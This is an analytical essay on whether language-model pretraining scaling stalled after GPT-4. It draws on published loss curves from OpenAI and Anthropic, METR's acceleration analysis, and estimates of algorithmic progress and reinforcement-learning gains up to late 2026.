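Another explanation for the apparent slowdown is that training compute grew much less after GPT-4 than before it. The leading models released in 2023 and 2024 used between about 2 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, at most five times as many as GPT-4, because hardly anyone had enough chips in one place for more. By the Chinchilla formula, a fivefold increase removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor, compared with almost half for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. So even if scaling was working perfectly, these models would not have matched the earlier jump.

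The idea of a slowdown spread quickly anyway. By January 2025, Caputo was warning lawmakers in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". He pointed out that new rules for advanced AI were mostly based on the assumption that progress came from larger pretrained models, while companies were turning to models that use more computation to reason before they answer.

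### Sutskever changes his emphasis

The reports carried more weight because Ilya Sutskever seemed to agree with them. He had co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist when it built GPT-3, and was one of the earliest and strongest believers in scale. He left OpenAI in May 2024 to start his own company. That November, he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, but he gave no measurements.

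A month later, in a talk at the NeurIPS conference, he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" because the supply of text is limited. Although computing power keeps growing, "we have but one internet", whose contents he compared to a fossil fuel. He expected developers to turn to agents, synthetic data and more computation when models answer questions.

He also showed a chart of brain mass against body mass in mammals, on logarithmic axes. Most mammals lie along one line, but humans and their extinct relatives lie along a steeper one. Sutskever saw this as a precedent for finding a different and better kind of scaling. The talk provided little evidence that gains had already slowed, because it was a forecast about the supply of usable text, which was not expected to run out until around 2028.

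In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said he thought the field was now returning to research, with much bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main evidence was the gap between models' test scores and their usefulness. He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second. He blamed poor generalization, meaning that models need far more examples than people do and still apply what they learn less reliably.

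Many listeners took this to mean that scaling was over. A few days later, Sutskever corrected them, saying that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing. His view is close to that of critics who thought scale could never supply certain abilities, and differs from that of the people who quoted him as proof of a plateau.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

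OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest model so far. Developers paid 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, the company's standard model. OpenAI's own tests compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
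| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

These are large gains over GPT-4o, especially in factual knowledge, as one would expect from a larger network. But a much cheaper model beat GPT-4.5 by a wide margin on mathematics, and that comparison shaped GPT-4.5's reputation. People were also less impressed by its answers than the scores would suggest. Andrej Karpathy, who estimated that GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, posted five pairs of answers from the two models and asked the public to vote. Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in four of the five. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers that July.

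GPT-5 followed in August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. Many users were disappointed, and some demanded GPT-4o back. But METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measured an improvement over o3, released four months earlier. It estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about two and a quarter hours, compared with about an hour and a half for o3.

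The complaints and the test scores are weak evidence about pretraining, because GPT-5 wasn't an attempt to scale it up. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, even though the name had led people to expect another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

OpenAI's leaders later admitted to some frustration too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reports that Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever, used those words at the release of GPT-5.5 in 2026. He also promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", which is easy to discount because he was launching a product.

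### OpenAI publishes its losses

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), Pachocki released the losses of OpenAI's pretrained models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of text that the models had not trained on. He uses another name for loss, log-perplexity. He thinks post-training mostly harnesses intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a "compressor" on a very large body of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a program that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. An ideal program would need about 1.4 bits to store each token at GPT-3.5's loss, and about 1.1 at the loss of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model.

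The table combines figures reported in two Chinese-language accounts of the data, 杨's *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
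| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

(GPT-3's 1.73 was for web text. Computer code is more predictable, so the two can't be compared.)

Pachocki ties abilities to these levels. At about 0.99 a model could hold a fluent conversation, which made ChatGPT possible. At about 0.91 it could reason usefully in writing, which led to the o-series of reasoning models. Major advances in computer security and higher mathematics came below 0.8, and at about 0.76 models began solving open problems that researchers had thought about for years. He expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, including some that nobody yet knows how to test.

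Pachocki's pairing of loss levels with abilities is suggestive, but he made it after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on this scale. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 has the same weakness as Gwern's in 2020, since it includes a loss but not the abilities that would come with it. The later models also had far more post-training than the earlier ones, so some of the abilities Pachocki credits to a level of loss may have come from post-training.

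### Was GPT-4.5 close to a floor?

The 2025 argument can be checked against these figures. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but by only 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. By Karpathy's rule of thumb, each half step in OpenAI's version numbers meant about ten times the pretraining compute. If that is roughly right, the second tenfold increase reduced the loss by less than half as much as the first.

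Anyone who had known these three numbers in early 2025 could have concluded that gains from pretraining were nearly exhausted. If the loss above the floor shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase, the three points put the floor at about 0.85, and GPT-4.5 had almost reached it. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is now far below 0.85, so the unpredictability of the text wasn't what held GPT-4.5 back, and floors estimated from a few models can be far off.

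The slowdown may partly reflect a change in how the losses were measured. thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published losses may not be corrected for this. A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new tokens covered 5% more text on average, GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 would be equivalent to about 0.83 in the old units, and its improvement over GPT-4 would be 0.076, nearly the same as the previous step. The real difference on OpenAI's code isn't public, but a few percent would be enough to change the conclusion.

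### The acceleration of 2026

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published an analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The analysis counted 13 models and fitted two straight lines to their losses by release date, letting the data determine where the lines met, which was in February 2026. Before then the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The fit excluded OpenAI's unreleased model. According to 机器之心, METR's range for the speed-up is about four to ten times.

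At the recent rate, a public model would get from Astra's 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months, while at the earlier rate it would take almost three years. But the recent rate is based on less than a year, and the earlier one averages over very uneven progress. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone equaled more than three and a half years of progress at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, which leaves very little between GPT-4 and the end of 2025. Thezvi reads the chart as showing almost no difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, with improvement resuming at GPT-5.3. Even GPT-5.5 only got back to about the level of GPT-4.5.

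The slowdown people sensed in 2024 and 2025 was real, at least in OpenAI's released models and by this measure. The chart can't show what caused it. The most deflationary account of the whole episode comes from a comment on *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). According to the comment, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept acquiring chips. Once it had solved its training problems, it applied two years of research at once, then used the chips it had accumulated for several larger runs in quick succession. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had similarly described the spring 2026 model as the result of a two-year research effort.

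Gw thinks this is the best explanation so far, though not certainly true, and that METR should have included it. It fits the timing well. It also implies that the 2026 rate is a temporary catch-up, because a company can use up a backlog only once. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, well below 0.156.

Another possible explanation is that AI has begun to speed up the research itself. Pachocki writes that models now contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, and he thinks a rapid series of basic advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027. If models caused the speed-up, it could continue or grow. For the first nine months, OpenAI's chart would look much the same under either explanation, so the next year of data should be more informative than further argument about the bend.

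### What the chart can't show

The horizontal axis of METR's chart is time, but measuring returns to scale requires knowing how much compute was used. For illustration, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.761 would take about 40 times the compute on GPT-3's curve, though the exponent for OpenAI's code may be different. If OpenAI used 400 times GPT-4's compute for Astra, its returns were much worse than in 2020, whereas using only four times as much would mean much better returns, though mostly from better methods. Either case would fit the steep line on the chart.

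Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says the figures confirm what he had been saying for a year, that pretraining was still improving but had become boring compared with reinforcement learning. It is fair to say that pretraining hasn't plateaued, because loss is still falling. He would also like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which OpenAI hasn't published.

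The test text is also narrow. It comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on copies from the web. But companies have been training models on more and more code, and a developer that moves its training mix towards code will lower its loss on code without necessarily predicting history or fiction any better. If the sample includes code written by OpenAI's earlier models, later ones might predict it well without being better at predicting text in general. The sample is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, but that matters less for the trend, since every model was tested on the same text and an unusually hard file would raise all their losses.

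Toby Ord, who has criticized the axes of scaling charts, suspects that the shape of this one is an artifact of measurement. Thezvi doubts it but doesn't rule it out. The change of tokens could explain part of the flat stretch before 2026, but not the fall afterwards unless OpenAI changed the tokens again. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic notes that technical choices late in training, such as a different learning-rate schedule or a second training objective, can also worsen the loss without harming the finished product.

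Nobody knows the floor, or irreducible loss, for this text either, and the size of Astra's improvement depends on it. Astra has removed almost half of the loss above the floor that remained after GPT-4 if the floor is 0.6, and about a quarter if it is 0.3. Pachocki accepts that the floor is unknown, and thinks that close to it even a tiny fall in loss would bring a huge gain in intelligence. Gwern made the same argument about the last bits, and the chart is not a test of it.

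### A second company's curve

Until December 2026, OpenAI was the only leading company with a public record of this kind. On December 4, Kaplan released Anthropic's, saying he was "responding in kind". *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because each company uses its own text and units.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
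|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss also has a flat stretch at about the time of the press reports, but it covers only three versions of the company's mid-sized model. Over the longer run, the loss has fallen much more steadily than OpenAI's. It fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model of November. The speed-up is smaller if only released models count. Even the full, roughly twofold increase in the rate is modest compared with OpenAI's sevenfold increase, though 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as plunging in 2026.

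This favors gw's explanation. If AI assistance had transformed pretraining research everywhere, Anthropic's curve should bend about as sharply as OpenAI's, since Anthropic also relies heavily on its own models for research. If OpenAI was instead recovering from a failure of its own, a company that hadn't failed should have a smoother curve, as Anthropic does. But two companies provide little evidence, and the table has no models from the fourteen months before Mythos Preview, so it could miss a bend in that period.

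Measured ability and pretraining loss improved at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently because of reasoning models. One was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's progress on this index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. By this measure, OpenAI's models were improving faster than ever during the years when their pretraining loss hardly changed. When the loss began to fall quickly, METR found no matching acceleration in the index. In 2025, OpenAI's pretraining had slowed, but AI progress had not.

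### The Stanford panel's verdict

Some experts still think scaling is reaching its limits. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel to assess the field every five years. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge led its third report, published in November 2026, with 12 panelists including Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years. But it argues that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

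Both arguments are about the inputs to training, not measured results. A shortage of good text is a serious prospect, though the estimates put it a year or two away. The argument about cost is stronger for the industry as a whole than for any single model, since one training run is now a small part of a leading company's budget. The panel finds that AI's economic effect doesn't yet show up in macroeconomic data or company returns, and concludes that "AI is not yet paying its way". If investors came to agree, they could stop paying for larger runs even if the runs were going well.

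The panelists also warned that their report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. OpenAI published its model losses 12 days later. Those figures count against the idea that pretraining had already stopped working, but they don't refute the panel, which could be right about data and money even as loss keeps falling.

Pachocki would dispute the panel's contrast between scale and smarter algorithms. His essay that September, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), described new algorithms as "discoveries along the path of scaling", because those with the most compute tend to make the progress on them. Over several years, he wrote, AI keeps becoming more intelligent as developers scale it to larger computers. By that definition, almost any improvement counts as a success for scaling, including the smarter algorithms that the Stanford panel expects to replace it.

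## How much later progress came from scale, and how much from new techniques?

Better methods account for 40% to 55% of the progress in language models up to 2025, by central estimates, and the evidence from 2026 points to a larger share. These figures are all rough. Some of the progress required both a better method and more compute, so it can't be assigned to either one.

Developers usually change scale and technique at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. A new model has more training compute than the last one, but also cleaner data, a better-tuned network and more post-training. Researchers have two ways of separating the effects. The usual measure of algorithmic progress is how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. Researchers can also measure how much more capable newer models are than older ones at the same pretraining loss, which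 shows what developers have gained outside pretraining.

### Compute saved at the same performance

If reaching a given score took 10²⁵ operations one year and 2 × 10²⁴ the next, methods have become five times as efficient. Few benchmarks last long enough for this comparison, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They fitted a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark to 1,324 scores, so that a model should get about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.

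To find out what compute buys by itself, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation, Meta trained four models of different sizes with the same recipe, so the differences in capability should come from compute. On average, the models fitted

C = 0.168 × ln F + b

where C is capability, F is the number of training operations, and b is the quality of the methods. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same increase from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much compute each year.

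The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a factor of 4, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress in methods.

The table compares this with two older estimates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from one of them, which covers 2012 to 2023. The other comes from Epoch AI's earlier figures, which Toby Ord used in his essay for Forethought. The last column compares logarithms because the effects of more compute and better methods multiply. If compute grows fourfold and better methods need only a third as much compute for the same result, the combined effect is twelvefold, and the share from methods is log 3 divided by log 12.

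| Period | Growth in training compute | Compute saved by better methods | Share from methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2023 | about 10 million times | 22,000 times | 38% |
| Up to 2024 | 4 times a year | 3 times a year | 44% |
| Up to 2025 | 5 times a year | 6 times a year | 53% |

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much scale contributed to individual models' gains. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on this measure, 0.49 above GPT-4. If Karpathy was right that it had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, scale explains 0.39 of that gain, or about four-fifths. GPT-5 scores another 0.56 above GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI estimated that it took less training compute, so by that estimate none of the gain came from a larger training run.

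### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold saving, but their first experiments explained little of it. They trained small models with and without the main improvements of the period, such as better optimizers and better ways of representing word order. Most of the changes made training less than twice as efficient. All the changes together, including the switch from older networks to transformers, made it only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements also overlapped.

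Most of the missing gain turned out to depend on scale. Before 2017, the usual network for language was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the transformers' loss fell faster as compute increased, so their advantage kept growing:

| Point of comparison | LSTM's compute relative to a transformer's |
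|---|---|
| A loss of 5.3 (very small models) | 7.9 times |
| A loss of 4.4 | 29 times |
| Typical compute in 2017 | about 77 times |
| Typical compute in 2023 (1.3 × 10²² operations) | 352 times (extrapolated) |

At the 2023 level, they attribute another factor of 3.7 to the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' advice to Chinchilla's, and 2.6 to everything else they counted. All the factors multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on compute account for 88% of that total.

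The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 had 6,000 times as many. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, which may be one reason their total falls short of 22,000. But if the direction of the result is right, the transformer gave larger gains as developers bought more compute. GPT-3 was already a transformer, so some of the later progress that seems to come from new methods may have come from scaling up the method it already used.

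One of Ord's criticisms was that better algorithms lower the constant in the scaling law but leave the exponent unchanged, so each improvement in quality still takes exponentially more compute. He seems to be right about the changes made to transformers between 2017 and 2023, since old-style and modern transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate in the experiments. The transformer itself is an exception because it changed the exponent.

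Gains that grow with scale can't be credited wholly to either side. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Suppose a developer starts with an ordinary network at 10²⁰ operations and ends up with a mixture of experts at 10²⁵. The total gain is equivalent to 400,000 times the compute, but how much of it the new design gets depends on which change the accountant puts first:

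| Order of the changes | Credit to the new design | Credit to more compute |
|---|---|---|
| New design, then more compute | 1.1 times | 364,000 times |
| More compute, then new design | 4 times | 100,000 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the design's share is less than 1% in the top row and about 11% in the bottom row. Neither figure is the correct answer, because the difference between them comes from combining the design with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them, so the gain can't meaningfully be divided between the two.

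This problem is much worse over a decade than over a year. In another of Davidson's examples, a company trains its 2026 model with three times the compute of its 2025 model. Its methods have become about 3 times as efficient when measured at the new size, and 2.5 times when measured at the old size. So a yearly figure like Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate is probably less inflated than the 22,000-fold one. However, Ho and colleagues assume that methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, and say they had too little data to test this assumption.

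A method that improves results only in large training runs may look useless in a small experiment, so researchers without much compute could discard it. With less compute, researchers would then find fewer new techniques.

### Frontier models on less compute

The clearest sign that methods have recently mattered more than size comes from Anthropic. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities over the previous few years. He disclosed a limit of 10²⁶ operations for most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, that limit counts the operations used for reinforcement learning.

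GPT-4 used about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so these models had less than five times as much compute as a model from March 2023. By Ho and colleagues' formula, a fivefold increase adds 0.27 to capability, and the best models had been gaining 0.55 a year. The extra compute therefore accounts for only about six months of more than three years of progress. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had already used about five times Anthropic's limit, but smaller training runs still advanced the frontier a year later.

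Anthropic may train models more efficiently than its competitors. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a founder of the company and Kaplan's co-author in 2020, believes it does.

The size of the final run also leaves out the compute used to find the methods. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need enormous amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company with GPT-3's budget could probably afford some of the resulting techniques but could not have discovered them in the same way.

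### What reinforcement learning and longer answers add

The most important new methods since 2024 work on a model after it has finished pretraining. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to reason in writing:

1. They collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks with tests.
2. The model writes many attempts at each problem, working through it in text before giving an answer.
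3. The program marks each attempt as right or wrong.
4. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable.

Repeating this over many problems strengthens the habits that lead to correct answers, such as checking a result or giving up on an approach that isn't working. Because the target is a correct answer, rather than the next token somebody wrote as in pretraining, nobody has to have written the reasoning down. Anthropic uses thousands of these training environments, according to 机器之心.

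A model trained like this can make good use of more computation while it answers. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for every token, however hard the question is. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, that is 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A ten-token answer gets ten times that and leaves no room for intermediate results. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it performs about 1,000 times as much computation, and each step can build on earlier ones. It can also detect a mistake and go back, which nostalgebraist had thought GPT-3 couldn't do without a larger system around it.

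### Ability gained at the same loss

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect any of this, so it helps separate the effects. The best-known comparison is from Kaplan's post, and 机器之心 reports the figures. The figures combine OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The last column gives Ho and colleagues' separate estimates, with o1 and o3 set to high reasoning effort.

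| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Ho and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |

o3's loss is only 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, but it scores 22 points higher. The difference in loss is too small to explain that gap. Even if lower loss accounted for GPT-4.5's whole ten-point lead over GPT-4o, a fall of 0.002 would add less than one point at the same rate. On both indexes, o3 gained a little over twice as much as GPT-4.5 did. Claude Sonnet shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, since versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had the same loss but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

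By Ho and colleagues' formula, getting from GPT-4o to o3 by scaling alone would take about 80 times the training compute, or from 40 to nearly 500 times depending on which Llama generation is used for the slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite a lower figure from Ho and Berg, who estimated that switching to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That estimate is for the switch in general, whereas o3 came out eleven months after GPT-4o and also had other post-training improvements.

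These comparisons show that the gain came from outside pretraining, but they don't show that it took little compute. OpenAI hasn't said how much compute it used on reinforcement learning for o3, and o3 needs far more compute than GPT-4o to answer a hard question.

Four OpenAI models are also a small, hand-picked sample. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov made a broader estimate in November 2026 from 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. They were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. For each one, he measured the pretrained version's loss, or error in predicting text, on text newer than any of the models' training data, correcting for differences in how the models split text into tokens. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from this loss and the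 model's release date.

The effect of the release date, which is how much better a newer model is than an older one with the same loss, was 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so 52% of their progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) would have happened with no improvement in loss. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured the loss on web pages or miscellaneous text instead of code, which weakens the suspicion that OpenAI's figures are misleading because they are based on code.

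This 52% and the 53% in the earlier table measure different things. Ho and colleagues count better pretraining methods as progress in methods. Ivanov counts them in the other 48%, because they lower the loss, and his 52% includes gains that developers got by using more compute for reinforcement learning. The 48% is therefore not the share that came from scale. If half of the fall in loss was due to better pretraining methods, only about a quarter of the progress came from larger pretraining runs.

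His sample probably understates what reasoning training has contributed, since every model in it is already a reasoning model and the original jump from GPT-4o to o1 happened before the data begin. However, Ivanov warns that the result may not hold for the leading closed models. thezvi attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and reasoning, before pretraining picked up again.

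### Do the new methods have diminishing returns?

When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. One showed accuracy rising with the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the other with the compute spent on answering. Both looked like straight lines, but Ord pointed out that the compute axes were logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required several times as much compute as the one before. He considers this worse than the scaling laws for loss, because the compute required grows exponentially with accuracy rather than following a power law.

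His reading of the charts is correct, but how bad the returns look depends on what is being measured. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so no method could keep raising it in proportion to compute. Ho and colleagues' capability scale has the same logarithmic shape, and they also found that it tracks the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people:

task length in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

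Combined with their formula for compute, this implies that task length rises as the 0.62 power of training compute, so models trained with ten times the compute can handle tasks about four times as long. The return is diminishing, but few customers would consider it poor. However, the exponent applies to the training compute of Llama models, and nobody has published a comparable one for reinforcement learning at a leading company.

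Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer, while a company pays for training only once. A model that needs 100 times as many tokens per answer may be worth the money for an open problem in mathematics but far too expensive for a search engine.

Reinforcement learning also had the temporary advantage of starting with little compute. If a company uses 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, it can increase the reinforcement learning compute a hundredfold and only about double the total. Another hundredfold increase would multiply the new total by about 50. So early progress in reinforcement learning could be fast even with steeply diminishing returns, and could slow down once further scaling requires large increases in total compute.

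The benchmarks don't yet show such a slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew 90% faster from April 2024, and connects the acceleration to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Growth in METR's measure of task length sped up by 40% in October 2024. The dates fit that explanation only loosely, since April was five months before o1's release. Ho and colleagues' similar method for finding accelerations also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed.

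nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning explains both the doubling of OpenAI's pace on this index in 2024 and the later one at Anthropic, which simply adopted the technique later. At each company, progress was about steady before and after the change. Many people had credited Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with research. If he is right, the technique raised the rate of progress once at each company, and there is no reason to expect another doubling from the same source.

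### New techniques, or more things to scale?

Training a model on whether its answers are correct ordinarily counts as a different technique from training it to predict text, and GPT-3 had no such training. GPT-4.5 is the nearest thing to a test of scaling without it, since OpenAI scaled up pretraining roughly tenfold and didn't train the model to reason at length. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, while o1 gained 15.5 with no improvement in loss. These figures support anyone who said in 2020 that the field would need new ideas as well as larger models.

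People who favor scaling can reasonably reply that reinforcement learning is older than GPT-3, and that self-play in Go was already one of Sutton's examples in "The Bitter Lesson". The method is also general, and it improves with compute. Developers supply problems and a checker, then have the model make many attempts, rather than writing rules for algebra or debugging. This is much closer to the progress Sutton recommended than to the hand-built knowledge he warned against.

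Reinforcement learning also depends on pretraining. In step 4 above, training can only strengthen a successful attempt if there is one. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If it succeeds once in a million tries, the chance is less than one in 10,000, and nearly all of the compute is wasted. Pachocki says that other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining, and this is one way that could be true. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 may then be like the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, large only because the model was already good enough to benefit from the new technique. Nobody has published a test that applies the same reinforcement learning to a series of pretrained models from GPT-3's level upwards. Such a test would show how much of the gain depends on the base model.

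The novelty critics were therefore right that a larger GPT-3 was not the most efficient way to get what came later, and that its loss curve could not be used to predict how well reinforcement learning would do. These claims are narrower than "scaling won't work". The enthusiasts forecast what would happen without new ideas, so they can't count o3 as a success for their forecasts merely because its developers also used a lot of compute.

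Kaplan has now suggested that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. Progress would then continue without larger training runs, though the developer would still need a great deal of compute to search for better methods.
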